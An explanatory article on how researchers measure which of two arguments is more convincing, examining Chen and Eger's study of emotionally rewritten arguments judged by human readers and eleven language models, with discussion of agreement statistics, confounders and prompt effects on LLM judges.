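# How language models judge which of two arguments is more convincing, and what emotional content does to the verdict

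## What it means to ask which of two arguments is more convincing

The convincingness of an argument is how strongly it persuades a given reader. Researchers in computational argumentation, the branch of language technology that deals with arguments, usually measure it by pairwise judgement, in which a reader sees two short texts on the same side of the same question and says which is more convincing. For years most of those readers were crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks over the internet. Researchers now ask large language models (LLMs) the same question and call a model in that role an LLM judge.

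In *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, Chen and Eger (2025) asked human readers to compare pairs of texts, including one pair from a UK parliamentary debate on a bill to create offences of dog and cat abduction. Both texts support the bill. In the first, a member of parliament describes dogs vanishing from gardens in the constituency and complains that the law treats stealing a family pet as no more serious than stealing a phone or a wallet, which the speaker calls an insult to owners and their "emotional trauma". The second text is mostly figures: more than 12,000 dog thefts between 2018 and 2022, or seven a day, and a 40% jump in stolen cats in 2021, to 560. Readers chose the more convincing text or marked the two "equally convincing". They also answered a separate question about which text stirred stronger emotions in them.

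Nobody can look up which of two arguments is more convincing. A researcher can only ask several people, see how far they agree, and check whether a model picks the argument most of them picked.

### Why researchers ask for a choice

Instead of comparing two arguments, readers could score each one separately, say from 1 to 5. *Efficient Pairwise Annotation of Argument Quality* (Gienapp, Stein and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons against this. Readers rarely treat the steps of a scale as equal in size, so averages of their scores can mislead. A reader who knows little about a topic may also have no idea what deserves a 3, whereas a reader comparing two texts can judge each against the other.

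Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Which argument is more convincing?*, were the first to collect such choices about online arguments on a large scale. They took comments from two debate websites, sorted them into 32 topics, each covering one side of a debate, and paired comments within each topic to get 16,927 pairs. Five crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged each pair and wrote a short reason for their choice. The researchers told them not to judge whether the claim was true or express their own position. About 3,900 workers took part.

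Both comments in one pair argued for compulsory physical education. The first, badly spelt, blamed 112,000 deaths on lack of exercise. The second said that some children understand nothing except physical education, "especially rich children of rich parents". Four workers chose the first comment, citing its statistics, its concern with health, or the harshness of the second. The fifth called the two equal because neither cited evidence.

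Votes like these are noisy. Habernal and Gurevych ran them through MACE, an algorithm that estimates how reliable each worker is, and dropped the 5% of pairs with the least certain labels. For a stricter version of the collection, they also removed all ties and any pairs that produced a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. That left 11,650 pairs. Some of the strict version's consistency therefore comes from the cleaning, and testing a model on it doesn't show how the model handles pairs that people found equally good. Simpson and Gurevych (2018) point out in *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning* that the procedure is also expensive, because an algorithm like MACE needs several votes on every pair.

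Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, gathered 6,257 short arguments and had people judge them both singly and in pairs, with 15 to 17 annotators per item. For a single argument, annotators said whether they would recommend it to a friend preparing a speech, and its score was the share who said yes. For a pair, they said which argument most people would prefer. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, averaged 0.1 for single arguments and 0.42 for pairs.

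That gap somewhat overstates how much more consistent pairwise labels are. Toledo and colleagues selected pairs whose single scores differed by at least 0.2, so that a clear winner was likely. They also removed pairwise annotators who agreed too little with the others, but applied no matching filter to the quality scores. Still, Potash, Ferguson and Hazen, in *Ranking Passages for Argument Convincingness*, also describe pairwise labels as often more consistent than scores. The two methods usually agree. In the data of Toledo and colleagues, the argument with the higher single score won 75% of the pairs, and 84.3% of those where the scores differed by more than 0.5.

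The price of pairs is their number. Thirty-two arguments make 496 pairs, and 64 make 2,016. Gienapp and colleagues cut the bill by collecting only some of the comparisons and inferring a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s. It gives each argument a number for its merit, and if the merits of A and B are a and b, then

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b).

An argument with merit 3 should be judged more convincing than one with merit 1 three times in four. A computer searches for the merits that make the observed choices most probable. On Habernal and Gurevych's data, 14% of the judgements were enough to produce a ranking that correlated at 0.92 with the ranking from all of them. Gienapp and colleagues then built a collection of 41,859 judgements on 1,271 arguments for about $806. They paid only one worker to judge each pair, so the collection can't show how often a second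 worker would have disagreed.

### Convincing, sound, and able to change a mind

These studies differed in what they asked readers to judge. Chen and Eger asked readers which text they themselves found more convincing. Toledo and colleagues asked readers to guess other people's judgment. Gienapp and colleagues asked separately which text had the better logical structure, which had the better style of speech, and which would be more useful in a debate. A model can do well on one of these questions and badly on another.

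None of the wordings is about whether an argument is sound. In logic, an argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. The comment about physical education won four votes out of five because of a number that the workers were told not to check. Soundness is also a hard standard for everyday arguments to meet, because it is often unclear whether a premise is true. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) therefore uses a weaker standard called cogency. A cogent argument has premises that are worth believing, relevant to the conclusion and together sufficient for it, but it may still fail to persuade its readers.

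Researchers use "convincing" in different senses. The philosopher Chaïm Perelman reserved "persuasive" for argumentation aimed at a particular audience and "convincing" for argumentation aimed at all reasonable beings. Crowd studies use "convincing" for what Perelman would have called persuasive, and Wachsmuth and colleagues remark that Habernal and Gurevych's labels reflect success with an audience.

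A verdict also doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. Someone who opposes the pet bill can pick the better of two arguments for it and still oppose it. Among Habernal and Gurevych's workers, 66% had no standpoint on the topic, 20% already held the view that the arguments defended, and 14% held the opposite view. To study changes of mind, researchers use other data, such as posts from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to replies that change it. *Persuasion Index* (2026), a framework for analysing persuasion, uses the 11,650 strict pairs for relative convincingness and the deltas for persuasive outcomes. An argument can win its pair but earn no delta, because it can be more convincing than the other argument without being convincing enough to change an opponent's mind.

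### Where emotion belongs

Aristotle distinguished three means of persuasion. Logos is the reasoning, ethos is the credibility of the speaker, and pathos is the successful appeal to the audience's emotions. The second text about pet theft relies on logos, with some ethos from the sources it names. The first relies much more on pathos, though it contains reasoning too: if losing a pet hurts more than losing a phone, the law should not treat the two thefts alike.

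Wachsmuth and colleagues combined Aristotle's scheme and later theories into a taxonomy of 15 dimensions. It divides overall quality into three broad qualities, and those into eleven narrower ones.

| Broad quality | When an argument has it | Narrower qualities |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency (logic) | Its premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient | Acceptability, relevance and sufficiency of the premises |
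| Effectiveness (rhetoric) | It persuades its audience, or strengthens agreement the audience already feels | Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriateness, arrangement |
| Reasonableness (dialectic) | It helps to resolve the issue in a way the audience accepts | Acceptability to the whole audience, relevance to the resolution, rebuttal of likely objections |

Emotional appeal is thus one of five parts of rhetorical quality, and it is defined more narrowly than in everyday use. An appeal succeeds only if the emotions it creates make the audience more open to the author's arguments. Emotional intensity is the overall strength of feeling that a text produces. A text that makes readers furious with the author therefore has high emotional intensity but does not make a successful emotional appeal.

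People have long disputed whether emotion should count in an argument's favour. One tradition treats it as a fallacy or a distraction, because feeling can stand in for missing evidence. Much work in language technology has followed this tradition, and Chen and Eger list several studies that treat emotional appeal as a logical fallacy for software to detect. Chen and Eger regard it instead as a persuasion strategy that is not inherently fallacious, and cite the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton among those who do not always count emotion as a fallacy. Wachsmuth and colleagues similarly list *unjustified* appeals to emotion among the fallacies, but add that pathos is "not necessarily reprehensible".

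On this second view, whether an emotional appeal is justified depends on how it is used. The distress of pet owners is relevant to how seriously the law should treat pet theft, but it would be a distraction if offered as proof that thefts are rising. A later section discusses what makes an emotional appeal justified. An LLM judge that marks down every moving text, or rewards every one, in effect favors one side of the dispute.

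### Counting agreement

To compare a model with people, researchers first have to reduce the people's answers to one label, usually by majority vote. Suppose three of five readers prefer the pet-theft statistics, one prefers the account of distress and one calls it a tie. The label is "statistics", as it would be if all five had chosen them, so it doesn't show how close the vote was. A split of two, two and one has no majority. In Chen and Eger's study, at least three of five human readers gave the same verdict on convincingness for about 78% of pairs, and all five did so for only about 10%.

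Researchers also collect several judgments from each model, because a model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. Chen and Eger ran each model five times and recorded the verdict as "equally convincing" when no answer won a majority. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, used three runs.

Raw agreement is a poor guide on its own, since two people who answer at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

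kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two readers judge 100 pairs, each chooses the first text half the time, and they agree on 70 pairs. They would agree on 50 by chance, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. If each reader instead chose the first text 90 times, they would agree on 82 pairs by chance, so an agreement rate of 82% would give a kappa of 0. The best of the 12 models that Ocampo and colleagues tested reached a kappa of 0.493 with human choices.

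Krippendorff's alpha can be used with any number of annotators, with missing data, and with ordered scales, where 1 against 3 counts as a larger disagreement than 1 against 2. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. If three labels are used equally often, annotators would disagree by chance about two thirds of the time. If they disagree 40% of the time, alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.67, or about 0.40.

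Wachsmuth and colleagues had three annotators score 304 arguments from 1 to 3 on every dimension of the taxonomy, and they report alpha for whichever two annotators agreed most. This choice favors higher alphas, but emotional appeal still had the lowest of any dimension, at 0.26, compared with 0.51 for overall quality.

A high alpha among a model's own answers shows that the model is consistent, but it is no evidence that the answers are right, since a judge that gave every text a 2 would be even more consistent. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024) had Google's 2023 model PaLM 2 score emotional appeal several times. Its answers agreed with each other at 0.98 when the prompt used simplified definitions and didn't ask for reasoning. Student annotators agreed with one another at 0.35 and experts at 0.21.

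Many studies report macro F1 to compare a model's labels with the human ones. For each label, the F1 score combines precision (the share of the model's uses of the label that were correct) with recall (the share of the true cases it found). Macro F1 is the plain average of these scores over the labels. Suppose the human majority chose the first text in 60 of 100 pairs, the second in 30 and a tie in 10. A model that always answers "first" is right 60% of the time, but its F1 is 0.75 for "first" and 0 for the other two labels, so its macro F1 is 0.25. With three labels, guessing would score roughly one third.

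Position bias is a preference for the text in first or second place, whatever the texts contain. The direct test is to show the judge every pair in both orders. Suppose that the same argument wins both times in 60 of 100 pairs, the judge picks the first text both times in 30, and it picks the second text both times in 10. The verdict then depended on order alone in 40 of the 100 pairs, even though the judge chose the first text in 120 of 200 showings, or 60%, which looks like a mild bias.

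An easier precaution is to shuffle the order. *The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2023) did this in its crowd experiment, which showed workers two machine-written arguments side by side. Shuffling stops the bias from favouring one kind of argument overall, although position may still affect any single verdict. Habernal and Gurevych shuffled too, and their labels split almost evenly, with 6,398 for the first argument, 6,394 for the second and 3,289 ties. Their crowd as a whole favoured neither position, though individual workers with opposite habits could have cancelled each other out.

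### Why emotional and unemotional arguments are hard to compare

Suppose most readers prefer the statistics on pet theft to the emotional text. Their preference could come from differences other than emotion, so it doesn't show that emotion weakened the second text. The first text has national figures and named sources, while the emotional one has reports from a single constituency and also makes a point about how the law classes pets, which the first doesn't make. A reader who chose the statistics may have liked having numbers, and would have liked them just as well in an angry speech.

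Statisticians call such a hidden influence a confounder. It affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, and so distorts the apparent link between them. Evidence is a plausible confounder here, because a speaker with good figures may feel less need to stir the audience, and readers like evidence. In a second study, *What makes a convincing argument?*, Habernal and Gurevych analysed 26,000 written explanations of why one argument beat another. By far the most frequent reason was that the winner was more informative. If unemotional texts tend to be more informative, they will tend to win even if emotion itself does no harm.

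Length can interfere in the same way. In Gienapp and colleagues' collection, longer arguments scored higher on all three questions, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.65, though these fell to 0.28 to 0.37 among texts of more than 100 words. Toledo and colleagues guarded against this by pairing only arguments whose lengths differed by at most 20%. That works for length because a computer can count it, but nobody has a complete list of the other ways two arguments may differ.

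Existing scores do not settle the matter either. In the data of Wachsmuth and colleagues, emotional appeal correlated with effectiveness at only 0.31, the lowest of any dimension below overall quality, while cogency correlated at 0.81. Emotion could still matter more to persuasion than this suggests, because 235 of the 304 texts received the middle score for emotional appeal, and the researchers warn that so many texts without emotion may hide the effect of the few that use it. The same three people also gave all the scores, so a good general impression of a text could have raised several of its scores together.

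Habernal and Gurevych examined about fifty errors made by their own prediction software. Several involved texts with very negative sentiment. In these cases, the strongly negative argument was sometimes the less convincing one and sometimes the more convincing.

If emotional arguments usually come with fewer facts, collecting more pairs of this kind will narrow the margin of error but not remove the distortion. To isolate the effect of emotion, a researcher has to keep an argument's content the same and change only how strongly it moves the reader. Chen and Eger attempted this by having a language model rewrite each argument with either more or less emotion.

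## The same argument with more or less emotion: how human readers judged

Chen and Eger began with pairs of arguments by human writers, both on the same side of the same question. One of them, E, was likely to stir a reader's emotions, and the other, N, was less likely to. GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, then wrote a calmer version of E and a more emotional version of N. Call these E− and N+. Each instance in the study consists of four pairs:

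- E against N, the anchor pair
- E− against N
- E against N+
- E− against N+

In all three rewritten pairs, the E side is less emotional relative to its opponent than in the anchor pair. It should therefore do worse after the rewriting if emotion makes arguments more convincing, and better if emotion puts readers off.

Readers never had to choose between E and E−. The two texts make the same points in different tones, so a reader who believes that serious arguments should be dry could pick E− without considering which text is more convincing. Chen and Eger wanted to keep such beliefs from affecting the verdicts. When either text is compared with N, the reader has two different sets of points to weigh, and the difference in tone is less noticeable.

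### Where the arguments came from

The study has 250 instances, 50 from each of five sources. Three of the sources are parliamentary, because politicians often appeal to emotion:

- **UK bills.** Speeches on five bills, about live exports of livestock, pet abduction, leave for parents of babies in neonatal care, the trade in shark fins, and holiday activities that harm animals.
- **UK debates.** Speeches from 2022 to 2024 on wars, refugees and migration.
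- **Bundestag debates.** German speeches from 2020 to 2024 on the same subjects.

For the bills, three human annotators labelled texts that GPT-4o had already marked as emotional, and judged only 53% of them emotional. The N texts came from the rest, so they are less emotional than the E texts but not necessarily unemotional. For the other two parliamentary sources, GPT-4o proposed pairs and a human annotator picked 50. The human check was needed because about one in five of the pairs that GPT-4o marked as sharing a topic and a stance did not.

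A fourth source was the 304 texts from an online debate portal that Wachsmuth and colleagues had scored. Chen and Eger dropped the least effective texts, chose ten topics at random, and took the five pairs per topic whose scores for emotional appeal differed most. The annotators had agreed little about emotional appeal, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

The fifth source is a set of German arguments about matters of fact. Velutharambath, Wuehrl and Klinger (2024), in *Can Factual Statements be Deceptive?*, collected them from crowdworkers, who had to argue for a given statement whether or not it was true and whether or not they believed it. According to *How Entangled is Factuality and Deception in German?* (2024), 19 of the 30 statements were true, such as that camels store fat in their humps, and 11 were false, such as that watermelon seeds can cause indigestion. Greschner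 and Klinger (2024), in *Fearful Falcons and Angry Llamas*, then had three annotators per argument label the emotions they felt. Chen and Eger counted how many of the three had felt any emotion. For each of 25 statements, they took the two pairs of arguments with the largest difference in that count.

The parliamentary texts average roughly 145 to 160 words and punctuation marks, while those from the debate portal and the German factual set average about 90.

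### What GPT-4o had to do

GPT-4o's instruction for E was to rephrase the text as an argument with the same stance on the same topic "without emotional language", keeping a similar style and length. The instruction for N was the same, but with "with emotions" instead. Neither instruction required keeping every fact. GPT-4o was also the first to check its rewrites, classifying each as emotional or unemotional. If the label wasn't the intended one, it tried again, for up to five rounds.

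Chen and Eger give an example for the claim that the British public supports aid for Ukrainian refugees. In E, a member of parliament describes Putin's "barbarous assault" and the "tidal wave of solidarity and generosity" that followed. In E−, the war has prompted "a substantial response of support across the country". N describes sanctions, military aid and a new "uncapped" scheme for people in Britain to sponsor refugees. In N+, the scheme is "limitless", the sanctions are "relentless", and refugees are escaping "the horrors of war".

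To check that the rewrites kept the content, Chen and Eger showed crowdworkers 50 of them next to their originals. Three people rated each pair for similarity from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that only style or tone differed and 4 meant the same claims with minor differences in content. The average was 4.5. GPT-4o therefore kept the main claims, but if most of the ratings were fours and fives, about half of them indicated a small change in content. In the refugee instance, for example, an association of Ukrainians in Britain has received "millions in donations" in E but is receiving "financial contributions" in E−, so E− loses a figure along with the emotion.

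### Who judged

Five people judged every pair. For the three English sources, they were one student and four workers from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants for studies. Two students and three workers judged the German factual set, and three students and two workers judged the Bundestag set. The Prolific workers were native speakers living in the UK or Germany. Chen and Eger hid instructions in some arguments, such as an instruction to select the answer equal to three minus two, and threw out the work of the 38% who failed at least two of three such checks. They ended up with 5,000 verdicts on convincingness, at a total cost of about €1,500. Language models later judged the same pairs.

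Readers judged batches of 20 pairs, each made up of five instances in all four versions. Chen and Eger could therefore compare each reader's verdicts with that reader's anchor verdict, which is much better than comparing different people. But each reader also saw every text twice and its rewrite twice in the same batch. Some readers probably noticed, and some may have repeated an earlier choice from memory, which would make verdicts look steadier than they are.

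Three of the four students had also helped select the pairs, so they had reason to know that the study was about emotion. At least two of the five readers of every Bundestag pair came from this group.

Readers disagreed a good deal, even about which text was more emotional. In the UK debates, all five agreed on this for only one pair in 200. On convincingness, Krippendorff's alpha for the two readers who agreed most ranged from 0.36 for the Bundestag to 0.61 for the German factual set.

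### Turning verdicts into rates

Chen and Eger compare each verdict on a rewritten pair with the reader's verdict on the anchor pair and sort the result into one of three categories.

| Verdict on the anchor pair | E side wins after rewriting | Tie after rewriting | N side wins after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| E wins | Consistent | Positive | Positive |
| Tie | Negative | Consistent | Positive |
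| N wins | Negative | Negative | Consistent |

A case is positive when the verdict moves towards the side that gained emotion, relative to the other, and negative when it moves away from that side. For each category c, the rate over n instances is

Rate(c) = (1/n) × Σ C(c, i) / 3,

where C(c, i) is the number of the three rewritten pairs in instance i that fall into category c.

A hypothetical reader of the refugee instance finds E more convincing than N. The reader finds E− and N equally convincing, which is a positive case. The reader still prefers E to N+, which is consistent, but prefers N+ to E−, which is another positive case. The instance has a positivity rate of 2/3, a consistency rate of 1/3 and a negativity rate of 0. If the reader gave three consistent verdicts on a second instance, the average rates over the two would be 1/3 positive, 2/3 consistent and 0 negative. Chen and Eger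 calculated the human rates for each reader and then averaged them.

A reader can find an argument far less convincing after a rewrite and still pick it, so a consistent verdict doesn't show that the rewrite had little effect. In the Bradley–Terry model from the previous section, an argument with four times its opponent's merit wins 80% of the time. If rewriting halves its merit, it still wins 67% of the time.

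### What the readers decided

In every source, the verdict stayed the same more often than it changed, with consistency rates from about 54% to 62%. Chen and Eger conclude that emotion does not influence people's judgements of convincingness in more than half of cases. That goes too far, because a change in convincingness counts only if it is large enough to change the winner.

When verdicts changed, the direction depended on the source of the arguments. In the parliamentary sets, positive cases exceeded negative ones by an average of 8 percentage points. On the debate portal, each made up about 18% of cases. In the German factual set, 30% of cases were negative and 14% positive, so adding emotion, or leaving it in, more often made an argument less convincing than more convincing.

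Chen and Eger conclude that emotion more often strengthens an argument than weakens it. Averaged over all five sources, though, the margin is tiny:

(3 × 8 + 0 − 16) / 5 = 1.6 percentage points.

The overall result is positive only because three of the five sources are parliaments. A study with more factual questions and fewer political speeches might well have reached the opposite conclusion with similar readers.

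The parliamentary result also varies between datasets. For the UK debates, Chen and Eger report 56% consistent and 25% positive cases, which leaves 19% negative. For the Bundestag they report 60% and 20%, which leaves 20% negative and almost no gap between positive and negative. They nevertheless describe positive cases as more common in all three parliamentary sets, so rounding may hide a small difference. Even so, the UK bills, which contain the speeches about stolen pets, exported livestock and babies in intensive care, must account for much of the average, with a gap of perhaps 18 points.

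Chen and Eger suggest that emotion contributed little on the German factual topics because those topics demanded evidence. This is plausible, since feelings have no bearing on a question such as whether sharks can get cancer. But the sources also differ in length, topic and how Chen and Eger picked the pairs, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the kind of question made the difference. Chen and Eger also didn't separate justified from unjustified emotion in this study, a distinction they later examined in *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation* (2026).

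### How many verdicts would have changed anyway

People sometimes answer the same question differently the second time, especially when two arguments are about equally convincing. No reader in the study judged the same pair twice, so nobody knows how often these readers would have changed their verdict on a text that GPT-4o hadn't changed. Some of the 38 to 46% of verdicts that changed must have changed for this reason, and the rates for positive and negative cases include them.

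Chance does not favour either direction, however. Imagine a reader who decides at random, choosing E 50% of the time, a tie 20% and N 30%, and whom emotion does not affect at all. The chance of a positive case is the chance of moving from E to anything else, plus the chance of moving from a tie to N:

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.31.

The chance of a negative case is the chance of moving from N to anything else, plus the chance of moving from a tie to E:

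0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.31.

The two are equal even though the reader leans towards E. Wavering therefore raises both rates by the same amount on average, which makes the gap between them more reliable evidence than either rate alone. A gap of 8 points, if it isn't due to chance in the sample, means that the rewriting changed at least 8% of the verdicts, but a positivity rate of 25% doesn't mean that emotion turned a quarter of them in its favour.

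By the same reasoning, the 18% and 18% on the debate portal could come entirely from wavering, or from real effects that cancel out, with emotion helping some arguments and harming others. Showing each anchor pair twice would have helped to distinguish these explanations. A later experiment on language models does subtract the changes that occur when researchers repeat a prompt unchanged.

Repetition would also have helped guard against careless anchor verdicts. All three comparisons in an instance depend on a single anchor verdict, so one careless answer there can produce three false changes. Each source yields 750 comparisons, but these rely on only 250 anchor verdicts from 50 pairs of arguments. A gap of a few points could easily disappear with another 50 pairs.

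### How much the emotion changed

The question about which text stirred stronger emotions was what psychologists call a manipulation check, a test of whether participants noticed what the experiment changed. Chen and Eger turned the majority answers into a score for each version of the arguments. The usual formula is the share of comparisons in which a text was the more emotional one minus the share in which it was the less emotional one, which gives a score from −1 to 1.

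| Source | E | E− | Drop after calming | N | N+ | Rise after adding emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK bills | 0.15 | −0.21 | 0.36 | −0.21 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| UK debates | 0.05 | −0.31 | 0.36 | −0.03 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Bundestag debates | 0.32 | −0.38 | 0.70 | −0.19 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Debate portal | −0.06 | −0.18 | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| German factual set | −0.38 | −0.46 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

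GPT-4o changed the emotion in the intended direction every time, but the size of the change varied widely. In the German factual set, reducing the emotion in E made almost no difference, while adding emotion to N made the second-largest difference in the table.

The likely reason is that E had little emotion to lose. Even before rewriting, it scored −0.38 in that set, below N's 0.08. Those two figures are not quite comparable, because E was judged against N and the highly emotional N+, whereas N was judged against E and the calm E−. But the scores in the set still limit how E can have scored against N alone. N+ scored 0.76, the average of its leads over E and E−, so those leads add up to 1.52. Neither can exceed 1, so its lead over E was between 0.52 and 1. E's score of −0.38 means that its results against N and N+ add up to −0.76, so it scored between −0.24 and 0.24 against N. E was therefore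 at most slightly more emotional than N, and it may have been less emotional.

Chen and Eger print one example from this set, on whether sharks can get cancer, and it makes this easy to believe, because neither argument seems likely to stir a reader's emotions. According to E, sharks, like humans, are multicellular animals whose specialised cells are prone to defects that can spread. Apart from its spelling mistakes, it reads like a biology textbook. According to N, other fish get cancer, scientists have already found it in sharks, and pollution adds to the risk.

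E does not strictly have to be the more emotional text at the start, because the rates depend on how the balance shifts afterwards. But if making E less emotional had little effect, the 30% of negative cases must come mostly from N+. Readers disliked the emotion that GPT-4o had added to factual arguments, which is a narrower finding than that emotion weakens factual arguments. Human writers might have made more convincing emotional arguments about sharks.

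Another possible explanation for the results is that readers simply preferred the originals. If calming a good speech spoils it, the verdict moves away from E, and the case counts as positive. If adding emotion to a dry argument spoils it, the verdict moves away from N, and the case counts as negative. This would explain why the German factual set leans negative, since N changed a lot there and E changed little. The UK bills fit less well, because GPT-4o added more emotion to N there than it removed from E, yet positive cases seem to have had their widest lead. Separate rates for E− against N and for E against N+ would help test this explanation, but Chen and Eger average all three comparisons. A paraphrase that left the emotion unchanged would be a better test, since it would show how many verdicts change because of rewriting alone.

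### Length and lost evidence

GPT-4o had orders to keep the length similar. In the two printed instances it did not always obey.

| Instance | E | E− | N | N+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refugees (words) | 136 | 70 | 158 | 169 |
| Sharks (words) | 72 | 57 | 76 | 95 |

All four rewrites got longer when emotion was added and shorter when it was removed. The calm version of the refugee speech is only about half as long as the original. Two instances out of 250 are too few to show how common this was, but it is an obvious hazard, because a model that deletes emotional language has to replace it or produce a shorter text.

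The link between length and ratings that Gienapp and colleagues found also appears in older data. Potash, Bhattacharya and Rumshisky (2017), in *Length, Interchangeability, and External Knowledge*, tried to predict the convincingness scores in Habernal and Gurevych's collection, the source of the debate-portal texts. Text length alone had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the scores, compared with 0.40 and 0.35 for the predictions of two trained models.

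If calmer versions were generally shorter, length may explain some of the positive cases in the parliamentary sets. Chen and Eger present the refugee instance as one where emotion helped. But a reader who found E− less convincing could equally have been responding to the absence of the emotion, the other 66 words, or the mention of millions in donations.

Length cannot explain the negative result in the German factual set, since longer texts should have done better there and the emotional versions did worse. Missing evidence might explain some of it. In the shark instance, N+, the emotional version of N, describes sharks as majestic, misunderstood kings of the oceans and their plight as shocking and sad. It leaves out the sentence saying that scientists have already found cancer in sharks, which was N's most direct evidence for its claim. Chen and Eger use this instance to illustrate a negative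 effect of emotion, but a reader indifferent to emotional language could have found N+ less convincing because of that omission.

*Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (Chen, Greschner and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, did count the added words. Four language models added emotion to 200 short arguments that contained logical fallacies. Three crowdworkers rated how convincing each original and each of the 800 rewrites was, from 1 to 5. The emotional versions scored an average of 0.04 standard deviations higher, which is almost no difference.

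The effect varied somewhat by technique. In the main study, arguments with loaded words scored slightly below the originals, those with vivid imagery slightly above, and those with personal stories highest. The techniques that added more words scored higher. In an earlier trial with eight models, replacing neutral words with loaded ones added 4.5 words on average, a sentence of imagery added 19.8, and a story added 24.5. Three techniques are too few to prove that length was responsible, and a personal story also gives the reader something that resembles evidence. Chen and colleagues also used very weak arguments. Readers gave 59% of all texts the lowest possible rating and felt no emotion in about half of them. Emotion that readers don't feel is unlikely to persuade them, and even emotion they do feel may not be enough to make up for arguments as weak as most of these.

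## Eleven language models on the same pairs, under three prompts

Chen and Eger then had eleven language models judge the same 1,000 pairs as the human readers: three from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o), three from Meta's Llama 3 family, three from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, and two from the French company Mistral. All of them date from 2023 and 2024, so they are old by the standards of late 2026. The smallest, Qwen2.5-0.5B, has half a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the largest whose size is public, Qwen2.5-72B, has 72 billion.

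Each model judged every pair five times under each of three prompts, at a setting that allows some randomness in the answers. A pair with no majority answer counted as a tie, so a tie can mean either that the model rated the arguments equal or only that its answers were split.

### The three prompts

All three prompts open with nearly the same instructions that the human readers got, then differ. Under these shared instructions, the model must answer 1 or 2 for the text it finds more convincing, or 0 for a tie, and should ignore grammatical errors and unfinished sentences.

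| Prompt | What the model must write | Verdict in the example answer | Reasons in the example answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Label only | A label, with no explanation | No example | No example |
| 2. Statistics | A label and a brief explanation | 2 | Argument 2 has more statistics, and Argument 1 contains logical fallacies |
| 3. Empathy | A label and a brief explanation | 1 | The judge totally agrees with Argument 1 and feels empathy |

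Chen and Eger call all three prompts "zero-shot", the usual term for prompts without solved examples. The example answers have no arguments attached and serve mainly to show the format, but each also contains a verdict and a view of what makes an argument convincing. Chen and Eger chose opposite verdicts and contrasting reasons to see whether the examples would bias the models.

In both example answers, the label comes before the explanation. A language model writes its answer in order, and each piece depends only on the prompt and what it has already written. A model that followed the format therefore gave its verdict before its reasons, so the reasons couldn't change the verdict. The request for an explanation could still have influenced the verdict, because the model reads the whole prompt before it answers.

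### How often the verdicts changed

Averaged over the three prompts and all five sources, each model kept about 48% to 68% of its verdicts after the rewriting. Positive and negative cases each made up roughly 10% to 36%. Only Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B changed half or more of their verdicts. Every model except Qwen2.5-7B leaned towards emotion, with more positive cases than negative ones. Human readers had kept 54% to 62% of their verdicts, with a slight overall lean in the same direction, and Chen and Eger conclude that the models broadly mirror human patterns.

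The consistency rates are less comparable than they look, because each human verdict is a single answer and each model verdict is the majority of five. Voting hides wavering. Imagine a judge that emotion doesn't affect at all, and that picks E 70% of the time and N 30% of the time whichever versions it sees. Two single answers from this judge match in

0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases.

A majority of five answers goes to E 84% of the time, so two majority verdicts match in

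0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of cases.

The same judge now appears much steadier. The human readers had a different source of steadiness because they could remember earlier choices from the same batch, while each model prompt contained only one pair.

GPT-4o also judged texts that it had written. If it was biased towards its own writing, it would favour E− over N, which produces negative cases, and N+ over E, which produces positive ones. This bias would raise both rates, without clearly raising one more than the other. The same applies to any other model biased towards machine-written text.

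### Why the prompts can't show what explaining does

Most models had similar rates under all three prompts, but Qwen2.5-0.5B and GPT-3.5 Turbo did not. Although both leaned towards emotion on average, their negative cases outnumbered their positive ones under the statistics prompt. Chen and Eger suggest that the mention of logical fallacies in the example may have led the models to treat emotion as a fallacy.

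Requiring an explanation does not seem to be enough to make models judge emotional arguments less favorably, since the empathy prompt also requires one and Chen and Eger report no reversal there. Something in the example answer must have contributed, but the example contains both a verdict and reasons. The statistics prompt differs from the label-only prompt in three ways: the model must explain itself, it sees a verdict of 2, and it sees statistics praised and fallacies condemned. The empathy prompt differs from the statistics prompt in both the example's verdict and its reasons.

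The verdict in an example can bias a model's judgments. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, as a judge of whether answers to questions about videos matched the reference answers. The model saw four example verdicts and then judged 200 answers from each of two question sets. It judged the same answers each time the examples changed.

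| Examples with a "yes" verdict | Accepted, first question set | Accepted, second question set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 of 4 (two versions) | 55.5% and 55.0% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Three "yes" examples made the judge far more lenient, but three "no" examples did not make it stricter. Ahmad and colleagues think the judge already tended to answer "yes", so the "yes" examples strengthened that tendency and the "no" examples only cancelled it. The three "yes" examples also had a different mix of question types, so their verdicts may not explain all of the increase in leniency.

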